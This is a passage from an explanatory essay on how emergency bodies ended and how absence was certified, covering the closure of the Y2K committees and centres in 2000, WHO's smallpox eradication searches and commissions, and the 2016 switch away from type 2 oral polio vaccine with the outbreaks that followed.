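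A proper evaluation would not have been difficult. Organisations that kept copies of their old software could have run a sample of it on spare machines with the clock set to 2000, recorded what broke, and estimated what each failure would have cost. They could then have measured what the repairs prevented in banks, small offices and factory controllers separately. This became harder as organisations discarded the old systems and the Y2K bodies closed.

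## Y2K: how the emergency bodies closed

By the end of March 2000, the four bodies that had led the American and international work on Y2K had all stopped operating. Well-known forecasts still put most of the failures after 1 January, but the people in charge did not use them to argue for staying. The only serious campaign to save one of the bodies was about a different threat, cyberattacks.

### Four closures

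| Body | Created | What set its end | Closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senate Special Committee | 2 April 1998 | The Senate resolution that created it | 29 February 2000 |
| International Y2K Cooperation Center | February 1999 | A schedule it announced in February 2000 | About 1 March 2000 |
| President's Council on Year 2000 Conversion | 4 February 1998 | Its own stated goal | End of March 2000 |
| Information Coordination Center | 14 June 1999 | A decision by the White House budget office | Dismantled in May 2000 |

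Only the Senate committee is known to have had an end date from the start. Nextgov's *Senate moves to form Year 2000 committee* (1998) reported that it would have seven members and $1 million to spend through 29 February 2000. The Senate voted it more money in 1999 and could presumably have voted it more time, but the committee published its final report on its end date and disbanded. *The Y2K Committee* (2000), in the Congressional Record, contains the Senate speech that the committee's chairman, the Utah Republican Robert Bennett, gave the day before. He recalled that many people had expected him to find an excuse to keep the committee alive for years, and he was proud that he had not.

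The President's Council had no end date. President Clinton's order creating it, the White House's *Year 2000 Conversion* (1998), told its chair, John Koskinen, to ensure that agencies' systems "operate smoothly through the year 2000". That wording could have justified keeping the council until December, but Koskinen aimed to finish in March. On 24 February he told reporters he was sure the council would do so, according to Kristina Goodwin's *Koskinen Expects Leap Year to Cause Few Y2K Problems* (2000). The council stayed to monitor 29 February, the leap day that some programmers had forgotten, and then disbanded, as Nextgov reported in *President's Y2K council disbands* (2000).

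The Information Coordination Center was the council's monitoring room, where officials collected reports of failures from agencies, states, industries and other countries. The White House's *Amendment to Executive Order 13073, Year 2000 Conversion* (1999), which set up the center, also had no end date. The center cost about $50 million and had around 175 to 200 staff. In March 2000 a spokeswoman for the Office of Management and Budget, the White House budget office, told Nextgov, in *Y2K center closing shop* (2000), that the center would close because "the mission has been accomplished to everyone's satisfaction", but the argument over its future showed that some people were not satisfied.

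### Forecasts with dates attached

Two weeks after the rollover, the journalist Bill Goodwin reported in *Was Y2K a costly non-event?* that experts had warned that only 5% of Y2K problems would appear in the first few days of January. The rest would emerge as computers reached month-ends, tax deadlines and the leap day. He listed sixteen danger dates, from the first payday on 14 January to 1 January 2001. They included 30 and 31 February, nonexistent dates that some faulty programs might have accepted.

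Gartner's less extreme forecast put 55% of failures, not 95%, in the rest of 2000. The firm expected the worst period in mid-2000 and some problems as late as 2003. Quiggin says the agencies coordinating the repairs also warned that a state of alert would be needed for some time.

These warnings were defensible. By late February the Senate committee had identified more than 250 glitches worldwide, none of them serious. If those were 5% of the eventual total, about 4,750 were still to come. If one in a hundred was serious, there was about an 8% chance of finding no serious ones among the first 250, and the rest would have included nearly fifty. The real count was much less exact, since most small glitches went unreported, but the lack of serious failures in January did not rule out serious failures that summer.

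Some of the hazard also remained when the bodies closed. The Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem noted that organisations still had to replace temporary patches, including the clock rollbacks that made up most of the repairs abroad. It considered 2038 as well, when the clocks in some Unix operating systems will run out. The committee could have cited these problems as a reason to continue, but it concluded that Y2K would have few lingering effects, predicted "minor nuisances" for the rest of 2000, and closed.

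People could check these forecasts on particular days, unlike the argument for an endless mandate. The first was the leap day, 29 February, for which Koskinen had predicted a few minor problems, mostly in software. He pointed out that it was a working day, when banks and stock markets were open, so people would notice faults at once. This made it a more sensitive test of office systems than 1 January, a Saturday and a holiday. It was a weaker test of embedded chips, which he thought the leap day was unlikely to affect.

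The faults on 29 February 2000 were small. Nextgov's *Computers leap last hurdle* (2000) reports that a US Coast Guard system failed to archive messages and that Bulgaria could not issue ten-year passports because they would have expired on 29 February 2010, a date that does not exist. In New Zealand the fault may have affected as many as 4,000 payment terminals, according to CBS News' *Y2K Bug's Last Gasp*, and the Jakarta Stock Exchange stayed shut as a precaution. Louisiana's main system for checking eligibility for Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes, was down for about ten hours, but the state had other ways to check.

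Koskinen said this was the last date his council would monitor, although he expected minor problems might appear at the end of March and on 31 December. One did appear early on 31 December 2000, when none of Norway's 16 new airport express trains or 13 new long-distance trains would start. "We didn't think of trying out the date 31/12/00," a spokesman for the manufacturer said, according to ABC News' *Belated Y2K Bug Bites Norway* (2001). The trains started after engineers set the clocks back to 1 December. The date was on Goodwin's list because some programs could not handle the 366th day of a year, though the manufacturer did not yet know whether that was the cause.

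The Norwegian failure shows a weakness in Goodwin's list. It named the days but not the number or severity of failures to expect, so one stalled fleet could count as confirming the forecast. Gartner's prediction of a mid-2000 peak was easier to refute. If serious failures had peaked then, the middle of the year should have been visibly worse than January, but Quiggin reports that date problems remained "notable only for their absence". Small failures could have gone unrecorded because the people who had been collecting reports had returned to their usual jobs, but a wave of serious failures could not have.

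Quiggin also says that Y2K programmes planned to run for several years closed within months. He does not name them, but he can hardly mean the Senate committee or the President's Council, which closed on schedule. His description may fit companies better, since CBS News reported at the end of February that businesses were handing the remaining Y2K work to their ordinary maintenance teams. Goodwin's call for vigilance on later danger dates was compatible with this. He thought that organisations which had prepared could fix later problems without hiring extra staff, so he was not asking for an emergency body to monitor those dates.

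### Defending the money already spent

Officials did argue that the uneventful rollover proved the value of prevention. When he announced the end of his committee, Bennett repeated a joke he attributed to the comedian Bob Hope, in which Hope complained that the army's vaccinations were a waste of time because he had never fallen ill on his tours. Bennett said that people who thought the Y2K money had been wasted were making the same mistake. The next day the Senate passed a resolution declaring that, thanks partly to the committee, the country had avoided "the first potential catastrophe of the new century". The International Y2K Cooperation Center complained in its final report that national coordinators were facing "second guessing" from people who had not been involved.

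These statements all credit the quiet to the people who worked for it, which is the fourth step of the loop that can keep a mandate going forever. None of them adds the fifth step, the claim that the harm would come if the body closed. Bennett credited his committee with helping to avert a disaster and closed the committee in the same speech. His claim was still self-serving, and whether the repairs were needed is a separate dispute, but he used the claim to answer critics of past spending, not to ask for more time.

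### A new job for the coordination center

In July 1999, before the Information Coordination Center had finished its Y2K work, officials defended its cost to the Senate as an investment in later efforts to watch for cyberterrorism, according to Government Executive's *Feds draw lessons for computer security from Y2K* (1999). Bennett asked at that hearing whether it was wise to spend $40 million to $50 million on something so brief. By 1 February 2000 he wanted the government to use the center for computer security, as Dorobek (2000) reported in *Bennett recommends shifting Y2K resources to security*. The two positions are consistent, because one can object to building an expensive facility for a short use and still look for another use once it exists.

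He had influential allies. Richard Clarke, the White House's coordinator for security and counterterrorism, recommended making the center a base for rebuilding systems after a cyberattack, according to Route Fifty's *Security advocates find it tough to ride Y2K coattails* (2000). That February, attackers overwhelmed several popular websites with traffic. AT&T, Cisco and KPMG, which had helped build the center, then offered to pay for a year of its operations if the government covered the hosting costs.

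The budget office refused, and Britt and Dorobek (2000), in *Y2K center closes; calls for IT security site go unheeded*, report the reasons given by Sally Katzen, a senior official there. She said the plan had always been to close the center after the leap day, so "we are doing what we said we would be doing". She described the date change as a specific event with a set time frame, and cybersecurity as "a much more challenging phenomenon" that might need something else. She thought the center had succeeded because of the working relationships between government and industry rather than its desks and screens. Koskinen and Katzen's critics agreed, but the critics feared that the relationships would fade without a place to meet.

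Keeping the center open would also have left the Federal Emergency Management Agency short of about $4 million worth of equipment. The budget office had promised the agency much of the center's equipment from the outset, and the president's budget was already based on that transfer. Early commitments like this give someone outside an emergency body a reason to want it closed on time.

The Senate committee was also drawn to cybersecurity but did not propose to take on the job itself. In its final report, it called protecting critical infrastructure, such as power and telephone networks, the next major challenge and recommended continuing the Y2K partnerships. It found that money for this work was spread over 15 agencies under nine congressional committees and asked the Senate to examine whether that arrangement was adequate.

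Closing the Y2K bodies may have had a downside. In September 2000 the General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, found significant weaknesses in computer security at 24 of the largest federal agencies. GAO's *Year 2000 Computing Challenge* (2000) called it unfortunate that the focused leadership of the Y2K effort had not continued. But it proposed a new permanent post, a chief information officer for the whole federal government, which Congress would have to justify on its own merits. The budget office opposed the idea, partly because Y2K, as a finite problem with a fixed deadline, had been much simpler than security.

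New York City, unlike the federal government, kept its Y2K command center, and officials drew on its resources on 11 September 2001. Bennett described this at a briefing covered by Nextgov's *Y2K prep helped terror response* (2001). The example is a reasonable argument for keeping a general emergency command center in a large city, but it does not show that the federal center would have helped that day, and it has no bearing on whether Y2K was still dangerous.

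### What made closing easy

The known date mattered most, because it meant that nobody had to settle whether the repairs had prevented a disaster before closing the bodies. In the example of the ten quiet years, closing the body is safe only if the threat is absent. After the rollover, closing was reasonable whether or not the date fault had ever been serious. If it hadn't been, the bodies had nothing to do, and if the repairs had prevented a disaster, most of the protection was in the repaired programs, which would keep working after the council that had urged the repairs was gone. Each danger date that passed also left fewer faults to find.

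A written expiry date helped less than one might expect, since the President's Council closed on time without one. The Senate committee had one, which meant it would close unless there was a vote to keep it. The Information Coordination Center had no written expiry date and was the only body whose closure people fought. This is weak evidence for setting a date, because the center also had $50 million worth of facilities to fight over.

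None of the American bodies had much power. The council coordinated agencies, the Senate committee could recommend laws but had no legislative authority of its own, and the center was expressly not a decision-making body. Few officials would therefore have lost authority they valued when the bodies closed. But bodies with so little power also placed few burdens on anyone, so there was little outside pressure to close them.

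The way these bodies were staffed also made them easier to close. Departments supplied the council's members and most of the center's staff, other agencies lent experts to the Senate committee, and most of these people had jobs to return to.

A government facing a threat with no set date could still borrow staff, limit a body's powers and write an expiry date into its charter, but it would not have Y2K's built-in deadline. Cybersecurity was already such a threat in 2000. If the coordination center had taken it on, no date like the leap day would have marked the end of the work, and protection would have depended on people continuing to watch for attacks. An expiry date would have been a date for reviewing the evidence, and somebody would have had to decide beforehand what evidence would be enough to end the work.

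## Smallpox: certifying absence by searching for cases

Smallpox had no set end date, so the World Health Organization (WHO) had to decide what evidence would be enough to stop fighting it. A group of scientific advisers wrote the main criteria in 1967, the year WHO intensified its eradication campaign and ten years before the last natural case. To be certified free of smallpox, a country had to go at least two years without a known case, and its health workers had to be searching hard enough that they would have found one. Certifying a country by mistake would have been dangerous, because governments planned to stop routine vaccination after certification.

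The official history is *Smallpox and its Eradication* (1988), by Fenner, Henderson and colleagues. Its writers were not neutral, since Frank Fenner chaired the commission that certified eradication, and Donald Henderson and Isao Arita had each led WHO's Smallpox Eradication unit. But they record many of the programme's mistakes, including some that outsiders would not have noticed.

### The two-year wait

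A lack of reported cases was poor evidence by itself that smallpox was gone. The history's chapter on method, *The Certification of Eradication*, cites Iran, which officially reported no cases after 1963 although the disease was back by the early 1970s. In 1971 WHO and the Indian government learned of serious outbreaks in a refugee camp in West Bengal only because an American epidemiologist spotted smallpox patients in a television news film. Some Indian health officers hid cases because their superiors took a case as proof of careless vaccination and punished them for it.

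Waiting helped because smallpox survives only by passing from person to person, so it would have to infect many hundreds of people to last for years. It would run out of people to infect in a remote area, and somebody would notice it in a city. Even poor reporting can detect a long chain of infection. If each case independently has only a 5% chance of being reported to the authorities, the chance that at least one case out of a hundred is reported is 99.4%.

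The choice of two years was arbitrary, and the 1967 meeting adopted it without much discussion. Later experience suggested that it was cautious. Health workers in Brazil, Indonesia and Nigeria found outbreaks 10 to 34 weeks after they thought transmission had stopped, well short of two years. After India's success, the Smallpox Eradication unit thought one year would be enough where active searching continued, but it kept to two years.

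### Searches, rewards and specimens

India had its last case in May 1975. Over the next eighteen months, teams searched the whole country three times, and assessors then revisited about a tenth of the villages to check that the searchers had been there. The counts in the table come from *Certification by International Commissions*.

| Search | Villages searched | Share of all villages | Rechecked villages that had seen searchers | Chickenpox cases found | Smallpox cases found |
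|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| October–November 1975 | 604,459 | 98.1% | 95.9% | 29,682 | 0 |
| March–April 1976 | 682,151 | 98.5% | 94.5% | 379,297 | 0 |
| October–November 1976 | 668,332 | 99.1% | 97.4% | 41,485 | 0 |

The third search employed about 152,000 people, including some 8,000 assessors. Between searches, health workers kept registers of everyone who had a fever with a rash. They entered nearly two million cases in 1976, and experienced supervisors found no smallpox among them. Laboratories tested 2,025 specimens in 1976 and early 1977, and all were negative. In 1975 they had found the virus in 141 of 702 cases, so they were able to detect it.

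Worldwide, testing increased as the disease disappeared. WHO's reference laboratories in Atlanta and Moscow tested 288 specimens in 1974, 4,650 in 1978 and 4,280 in 1979. None was positive after October 1977.

Rewards gave people a reason to report cases that officials might have preferred to hide. If a health officer suppressed a report, a junior colleague who wanted the money could report the case to the officer's superiors. India raised its reward to 1,000 rupees, about $100, two months after its last case, and in 1978 WHO offered $1,000 for a confirmed case anywhere in the world that had spread from person to person. Reports came in from many countries, including France and the United States, but all were false alarms and nobody collected the money.

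### Would the searchers have found a case?

Assessors also used the reward to test the searchers. They asked villagers whether they had heard of it and how much it was worth. Because WHO and governments raised the amount from time to time, the answer suggested when someone had last told them about it.

Chickenpox provided another check on the searches. It was common and can look like smallpox, so a team that found plenty of chickenpox would probably have found smallpox too. Pakistan paid searchers one rupee for each chickenpox case they recorded in a national search in January 1976. Testers can check their searches for faults in AI models in a similar way, by planting known faults and counting how many they find.

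Survey teams could find evidence of past smallpox cases by looking for scars. In Asia, about 70% of people who survived variola major, the more severe form of the disease, had permanent pockmarks on their faces. The teams examined children up to the age of fifteen. Some of these children had been alive when smallpox was still spreading, so supervisors had reason to doubt the work of a team that found no scarred children at all. The age of the youngest scarred child helped to date the last outbreak. A survey of 465,892 young people in Bangladesh in 1976 found 417 who had caught smallpox in 1972, 329 in 1973, 139 in 1974, 54 in 1975 and none in 1976.

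In Burma this check showed that a national survey was unreliable. National teams examined 1.97 million children and reported no pockmarks. International inspectors then examined about 58,000 people, including some 34,000 children, and found 399 with pockmarks, 14 of them children under fourteen. At that rate the national teams should have found roughly 800 scarred children. The comparison is rough because inspectors tended to choose high-risk areas, but that does not easily explain a count of zero. Fenner and colleagues suggest that the teams may have misunderstood what counted as a pockmark. The inspectors certified Burma on other evidence, including their own survey, which found nobody who had been infected after 1968.

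Pockmark surveys were of little use for variola minor, the milder form. A study in Somalia found scars in only 7% of patients a year after recovery. Health workers there and in Ethiopia relied instead on repeated searches and on laboratory tests of people who seemed to have chickenpox.

### What repeated searches can show

Bayes' rule gives the value of a series of clean searches. Let *p* be the probability, before the searches, that the disease remains. Let *s* be the sensitivity of each search. One search then misses existing disease with probability 1 − *s*, and *n* independent searches all miss it with probability (1 − *s*)^*n*. If the disease has gone, and there are no false alarms, every search is clean. After *n* clean searches, the probability that the disease remains is therefore:

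p(1 − s)^n / [p(1 − s)^n + 1 − p]

Suppose the starting probability that the disease is still present is 0.5, and three searches, each with a sensitivity of 0.8, find no cases. If the disease is present, the chance that all three miss it is 0.2³ = 0.008, so the formula puts the probability that it remains at 0.004 / 0.504, or about 0.8%. The three searches multiply the odds that the disease has gone by 125, whereas ten quiet years in the earlier example of an emergency body multiplied the odds that the threat was absent by only 1.1.

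The calculation depends on the assumption that the searches are independent. Suppose that every search misses the same fifth of the country and finds everything elsewhere, and that any remaining disease is equally likely to be anywhere. Each search still has a sensitivity of 0.8, but the probability that the disease remains is about 17% after the first clean search and does not fall with further clean searches.

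Bangladesh shows how misleading the formula can be. Assessors found that its eight national searches had each covered between 78% and 87% of their targets. If coverage were the same as sensitivity and the searches were independent, the probability of remaining smallpox would fall from one in two to about one in 180,000. That figure is not credible, because a household that one team overlooked was probably easy for the next team to overlook, and a family could hide a patient from a team that did visit.

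In 1977, local teams in Ethiopia were supposed to visit every farmers' association, a type of rural cooperative, four times a year. According to *The Completion of Global Certification*, they reached 86% of the associations, many several times and some only once, and missed the other 14% entirely. The programme replaced this system in 1978, and its workers reached 20,322 of the 20,828 associations between November 1978 and April 1979.

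War made the Ogaden desert harder to search. It had about 1.4 million people, roughly 5% of Ethiopia's population, but Ethiopia's last known case had occurred there in August 1976. The Ethiopian teams had to withdraw after the kidnappings of a helicopter pilot and a WHO epidemiologist and Somalia's invasion in July 1977. Even if there were only a 5% chance that any remaining smallpox was in a place no search could reach, the probability that smallpox remained would be 5.4% after three searches elsewhere found no cases, compared with 0.8% if searches could reach everywhere. Further searches of the same places could never bring it below about 4.8%.

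WHO instead entered the Ogaden from Somalia. Its staff there obtained the consent of the Western Somalia Liberation Front, which controlled the area, and hired local workers who had lost their jobs with the Ethiopian programme. They visited hundreds of villages and watering places. In later searches of the districts that most worried WHO, an Egyptian epidemiologist, Mohamed El Naggar, supervised visits to 33,000 houses.

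Investigators found no smallpox, but they could not explain one specimen from July 1977. It contained a few poxvirus particles, nothing grew from it in the laboratory, and they could not examine the patient again. Contamination with vaccine probably explained similar results from other patients. Later searches in the same district are better evidence than this specimen, and so is Somalia's experience. Smallpox had spread from the Ogaden to Somalia in 1976, and nomads were still crossing the border. If the disease had survived in the Ogaden, some of the nine national searches in Somalia in 1978 and 1979 should have found cases.

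### The commissions

WHO did not want its own staff to have the final word, because they had a stake in announcing success. International commissions of outside experts therefore examined each country's records and visited places they chose themselves. Members could spare only three or four weeks and could see very few of the inhabitants, so they mainly judged whether the country's own system would have found a case. Officials running an emergency body usually have the opposite interest, since their jobs depend on the threat continuing, but outside review is the remedy for that bias too.

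The first commission, for South America in 1973, was poor. Brazil's secretary of public health chaired it at the Brazilian government's insistence, although Brazil was the main country under examination. Fenner and colleagues call its review of the records superficial and criticise it for advising the whole continent to continue routine vaccination. The second criticism seems less fair, because smallpox was still spreading elsewhere. Later commissions gave similar advice to Afghanistan, Pakistan and central Africa, and countries kept vaccinating until the whole world was certified free of smallpox.

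For its 1974 commission on Indonesia, WHO invited members from Australia and Malaysia, neighbours that would be at risk if smallpox remained. One member had heard rumours of cases in Sumatra, and the other thought there were almost certainly cases in the slums of Jakarta. The Smallpox Eradication unit was pleased, because a certificate that these two accepted would convince others. Indonesia's head of disease control told the commission to "go anywhere, with anyone, and make any inquiries".

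From then on, a commission could either certify a country or list what the country had to do first. But even strict commissions would rarely have refused to certify, because WHO staff visited beforehand and decided when a country was ready.

Seventy-nine countries needed special measures for certification. International commissions certified 63 of them. A Global Commission, which WHO set up in 1978, assessed the other 16 from expert visits or detailed reports. All other governments signed statements that their countries had had no cases for at least two years. On 9 December 1979 the Global Commission certified the last two countries, China and Cambodia, and its members signed a declaration that smallpox had been eradicated worldwide.

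The Global Commission was less independent than the plan required, because its members included Henderson and officials who had run the programmes in Nepal and Somalia. But some members were hard to satisfy about China. When Arita asked members by letter in August 1979 whether to certify the country, eight said yes, five wanted to discuss it in December and six did not reply. They had little time left, but the delay brought further information about Tibet.

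Even so, the evidence on China had a gap. In the 1980s WHO learned of outbreaks in northern China between 1962 and 1965, with a total of 318 cases. Traditional healers had caused them through variolation, which means deliberately infecting people with smallpox to make them immune. When vaccine ran short, parents turned to these healers, who had kept the virus in jars of honey and renewed it by infecting their own children each year. The scar surveys that the Global Commission saw came from Yunnan and Tibet, far from these outbreaks. The Commission was still correct to conclude that China was free of smallpox in 1979, but it had not known that healers had kept the virus alive for years without any reported cases.

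### Birmingham

On 28 July 1978, WHO's weekly bulletin described laboratories as the only possible remaining source of infection. WHO had identified at least 76 laboratories with stocks of the virus, and at least 14 still had them. Smallpox had not been endemic in Britain since 1934, but within weeks of the bulletin it appeared in Birmingham, where a university laboratory was using the virus in experiments. Janet Parker, a medical photographer who worked in the same building, died of the disease.

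A field search could not have detected this danger, because searchers looked for people with a rash, not for virus stored in freezers. A team could have visited every house in Birmingham that July and correctly reported no cases. WHO knew about this limit when it chose its criteria. It defined eradication as the end of the disease in people, not the destruction of the virus, because it had no practical way to check every laboratory freezer in the world.

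The Global Commission treated the Birmingham outbreak as if a traveller had brought smallpox into a country already free of it. Counting it as an ordinary outbreak would have restarted the two-year wait and extended it to the autumn of 1980. The decision had precedents. The 1971 criteria already excluded contained imported cases, and WHO had treated a 1973 laboratory outbreak in London the same way. But the criteria mentioned only importations, so the commission was stretching them. Its reasoning was sound for the question it had to answer, which was whether smallpox was still spreading naturally.

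### What ended and what stayed

On 8 May 1980 WHO's member states accepted the Global Commission's findings that smallpox was gone and that there was no evidence it would return as an endemic disease. Governments could end routine vaccination and stop asking travellers for vaccination certificates. The eradication programme also ended.

Some protection remained after eradication. The Global Commission made 19 recommendations, including keeping enough vaccine in reserve for 200 million people. Laboratories gradually gave up their stocks of virus, and China destroyed its own in January 1981. Today only two laboratories, one in the United States and one in Russia, hold the virus with international approval.

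Member states have repeatedly put off destroying these last stocks. In 1996 they set a date of June 1999, which they later moved to 2002 and then dropped. People who want to keep the virus say researchers need it to develop drugs, vaccines and tests in case someone releases smallpox from a hidden stock. Opponents answer that every laboratory with the virus could have an accident like Birmingham's. Hidden or forgotten stocks are a real possibility, since American government scientists found vials from the 1950s in a storage room near Washington in 2014.

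The argument for keeping stocks of smallpox virus could be made forever, because no search can rule out a hidden vial. Its supporters could set an end point by listing the drugs and tests that researchers still need live virus to develop, and agreeing to destroy the stocks once those are finished.

### Why smallpox was easy to search for

Almost everyone who could spread smallpox had a visible rash. Infections without symptoms were rare and did not lead to further cases. The virus did not lie dormant in people who had recovered, and it had no animal host. An earlier plan to eradicate yellow fever worldwide became untenable in the 1930s, when scientists realised that animals also carried that virus.

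These properties also let searchers check whether smallpox was gone without withdrawing vaccination to see what happened. A lack of reported cases in 1977 could not by itself show whether the virus was gone or vaccination was holding it back. But unless it was stored in a laboratory or a healer's jar, a virus that was being held back would still have had to infect somebody, and that person would have had a rash that searchers could look for.

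Few other threats are as easy to see as smallpox. Fenner and colleagues warn in *Smallpox and its Eradication* that the programme cannot be a template for campaigns against other diseases. Tuberculosis can lie dormant for years, and plague lives in rodents. Poliovirus usually spreads through people who never become paralysed, so its absence was much harder to establish when governments began withdrawing a polio vaccine.

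## Polio type 2: a correct certificate and a failed withdrawal

In September 2015 an international commission certified that wild poliovirus type 2 had been eradicated. Seven months later about 155 countries and territories stopped giving children the oral vaccine against it. The certificate has held up, and the wild virus was last detected in India in 1999. But in the eight years after the withdrawal, type 2 virus descended from the vaccine paralysed more than 3,300 children.

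### How the vaccine can cause polio

Poliovirus has three types, and immunity to one gives little protection against the others. The oral vaccine contains live, weakened virus. According to *Type 2 poliovirus detection after global withdrawal of trivalent oral vaccine*, the vaccine is cheap and easy to give, and its virus multiplies in the intestine, producing immunity there that limits further infection and spread. The weakened virus can also pass from a vaccinated child to other people and immunise some of them.

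The vaccine virus's ability to spread also makes it dangerous. It mutates as it multiplies and can regain the ability to paralyse. It directly paralyses one or two of every million people vaccinated, and it starts an outbreak about once for every 500 million people vaccinated. Outbreaks start where few people are immune, because the virus can pass from person to person for long enough to become as dangerous as the wild virus. Where most people are immune, it usually dies out first.

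The injected vaccine contains killed virus, so it cannot cause polio. It protects recipients from paralysis but is much worse at stopping the virus from spreading. Israel relied on it alone after 2004, and wild type 1 virus later circulated there silently even though most children had been vaccinated.

### The reasons for the switch

By 2015 the oral vaccine was the only remaining cause of type 2 polio. *Introduction of Inactivated Poliovirus Vaccine and Switch from Trivalent to Bivalent Oral* (2015) reports that outbreaks of vaccine-derived virus had paralysed 686 people since 2006, and that type 2 caused more than 97% of these cases. The Global Polio Eradication Initiative (GPEI), a partnership that includes WHO and UNICEF, therefore planned to replace the three-type oral vaccine with one containing only types 1 and 3. If the old vaccine had stayed in use, it would have continued to paralyse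 children every year.

Countries had to switch together, because one that kept using the old vaccine could have exported type 2 virus to neighbours whose immunity was falling. The planners expected some outbreaks after the switch, because each year's newborns would grow up without type 2 immunity. They intended to raise immunity beforehand with extra vaccination campaigns, add at least one injected dose to every country's routine schedule, and keep a reserve of type 2 oral vaccine for fighting outbreaks. Using the reserve was risky, because it contained the same live virus and could start new outbreaks.

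### Conditions that did not bind

In 2013, GPEI published its conditions for the switch. *Evaluation of the 2016 switch from tOPV to bOPV* (Molodecky and Sutter, 2024) checked each one.

| Condition | Situation at the switch | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| Wild type 2 virus eradicated | Certificate in September 2015 | Yes |
| Enough two-type oral vaccine for every country | No shortages | Yes |
| All countries switch within the same two weeks | A few delays until May | Yes |
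| No persistent vaccine-derived type 2 virus | Outbreak in Borno, Nigeria, reported on 28 April 2016 | No |
| Injected vaccine in every country | About half the necessary doses | No |
| Reserve of type 2 oral vaccine | 519 million doses, against 750 million planned | No |
| Surveillance good enough to find type 2 virus | Seven undetected outbreaks | No |
| Ability to carry out the planned outbreak response | Too little vaccine for the planned campaigns | No |
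| Old vaccine collected and destroyed within three months | Stocks left in several countries | No |

The programme met conditions on the wild virus, the replacement vaccine and the timing, but most of the conditions it missed concerned whether vaccine-derived virus could spread and whether anyone could stop it.

Some of the failures became known only later. The programme had looked for persistent outbreaks between March and September 2015, so the Borno report came after the decision. Molodecky and Sutter describe this condition as "largely met" in their main text but mark it as not met in their annex. The programme also did not know at the time about the seven outbreaks it had missed. One of them, in the Philippines, was detected only in 2019, about five years after it began.

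Such outbreaks are hard to find because type 2 virus paralyses only about one in 2,000 of the people it infects. An outbreak of 1,000 infections has about a 61% chance of paralysing nobody. Smallpox outbreaks were easier to find because almost every patient had a rash. Testing sewage is a more sensitive way to find polio than looking for paralysed patients, but many countries did not do it. In March 2015, sewage tests found vaccine-derived type 2 virus in Nigeria and Pakistan, although nobody had found a paralysed patient since December 2014.

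The shortage of injected vaccine, by contrast, was clear by 2015. The programme had secured 233 million doses and was 208 million short. It sent the available doses to the countries it thought most at risk, and 20 others had to wait. Angola and Ghana were among those 20 because they had no history of vaccine-derived type 2 outbreaks. Angola later had 142 cases and Ghana 33.

### Eight years of outbreaks

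The first two years went well, with known outbreaks in only four countries. Pakistan and Syria stopped theirs quickly, but the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Nigeria did not, and the virus spread to their neighbours. Molodecky and Sutter give these figures for the following years, each running from May to April.

| Year | Children paralysed by vaccine-derived type 2 virus | Countries with cases |
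|---|---|---|
| 2018–19 | 84 | 7 |
| 2019–20 | 544 | 21 |
| 2020–21 | More than 1,000 | 24 |
| 2021–22 | 758 | 20 |
| 2022–23 | 601 | 20 |

*Update on Vaccine-Derived Poliovirus Outbreaks* (Alleman, Jorba and colleagues, 2020) reports that forecasters had predicted outbreaks would fall towards zero four years after the switch. They had assumed that countries would control any outbreak quickly.

*Historical and current spatiotemporal patterns of wild and vaccine-derived poliovirus spread* counts 75 outbreaks between May 2016 and September 2023. The median outbreak caused five cases, while the largest had already caused 578 and was still going. A few failures to stop the virus therefore led to most of the cases.

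The vaccine used to fight the outbreaks also started new ones. Of 26 vaccine-derived strains that appeared in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, 22 came from type 2 vaccine used inside the country. As the reserve ran low, the programme made its campaigns smaller. It used about 110 million doses in 2018–19 and about the same number in 2019–20, although cases rose more than sixfold. In 2019–20, 42% of detections were in areas that recent campaigns in the same country had missed.

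Molodecky and Sutter conclude that "the switch was a failure". They put GPEI's spending on outbreak response alone at more than $1.8 billion. They also report that cases rose tenfold, from 318 between January 2010 and April 2016 to more than 3,300 in the eight years after the switch. Since the second period was longer, the yearly rate rose about eightfold.

The switch also spared some children. *Immunization Against Poliomyelitis and the Challenges to Worldwide Poliomyelitis Eradication* estimates that the switch and the injected vaccine together prevented 150 to 300 cases a year of paralysis caused directly by vaccination, or 1,200 to 2,400 over eight years. If outbreaks had continued at their earlier rate of about 50 cases a year, they would have caused about 400 cases in that time, so the switch was followed by roughly 3,000 extra cases. On these figures, the switch led to 600 to 1,800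 more cases of paralysis than it prevented. This estimate is rough. Outbreaks might have grown without the switch, in which case the estimate overstates its harm. Countries could also have introduced the injected vaccine without the switch, in which case the estimate credits it with preventing too many cases.

### The newer vaccine and the position in 2026

A new type 2 oral vaccine, designed to mutate back less easily, came into use in March 2021. GPEI's *OPV Cessation* reports more than 1.2 billion doses in 42 countries and a fall of about 60% in type 2 cases between 2020 and 2023. But by May 2024 the new vaccine had itself started at least 15 outbreaks or potential outbreaks in ten countries, with 94 cases. Some countries had also delayed their response to outbreaks while they waited for the vaccine.

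Type 2 virus was still spreading in 2025. *The African Polio Laboratory Network* lists 22 poliovirus outbreaks in ten African countries that year, 19 of them caused by vaccine-derived type 2 virus. One strain from Nigeria had already reached 21 other African countries. Huseynov, Saxentoff and colleagues (2025), in *Notes from the Field*, report related virus in wastewater from 16 European cities in late 2024, but no human cases.

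The figures for 2026 are better. *Africa moves closer to polio-free future as detections fall 33%, WHO says* (Paul, September 2026) reported 183 cases and five closed outbreaks in WHO's African Region. The headline refers to detections, which can include sewage samples, so some of the 183 may not be paralysed children. *Impediments to Progress Toward Polio Eradication During 2014–2024* (Wassilak, Mohamed and Bigouette, 2025) warns that cuts to GPEI's funding in 2025 could reverse the progress.

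WHO declared the international spread of polio an emergency in May 2014 and, according to GPEI's *Public Health Emergency Status*, extended its emergency recommendations again in May 2026. Twelve years is a long time for an emergency, but both wild type 1 and vaccine-derived viruses have continued to paralyse children, so the case for extending this one does not rely on an absence of cases.

### Two different claims

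The 2015 certificate stated that wild type 2 virus was no longer circulating. But the withdrawal would be safe only if no type 2 virus from any source circulated afterwards among people without immunity. The virus could come from an undetected outbreak, a forgotten vial or the vaccine used to fight the next outbreak.

Evidence against the second claim existed when the commission issued its certificate. *Virologic Monitoring of Poliovirus Type 2 after Oral Poliovirus Vaccine Type 2* (Diop, Asghar and colleagues, 2017) records outbreaks of vaccine-derived type 2 virus in five countries in 2015. The certificate was still correct because those viruses were not wild, but they were as dangerous as wild virus to a child without immunity.

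The two claims differed much less for smallpox. The smallpox vaccine used a different virus, which could not turn into smallpox, so once the disease was gone, vaccination could not bring it back.

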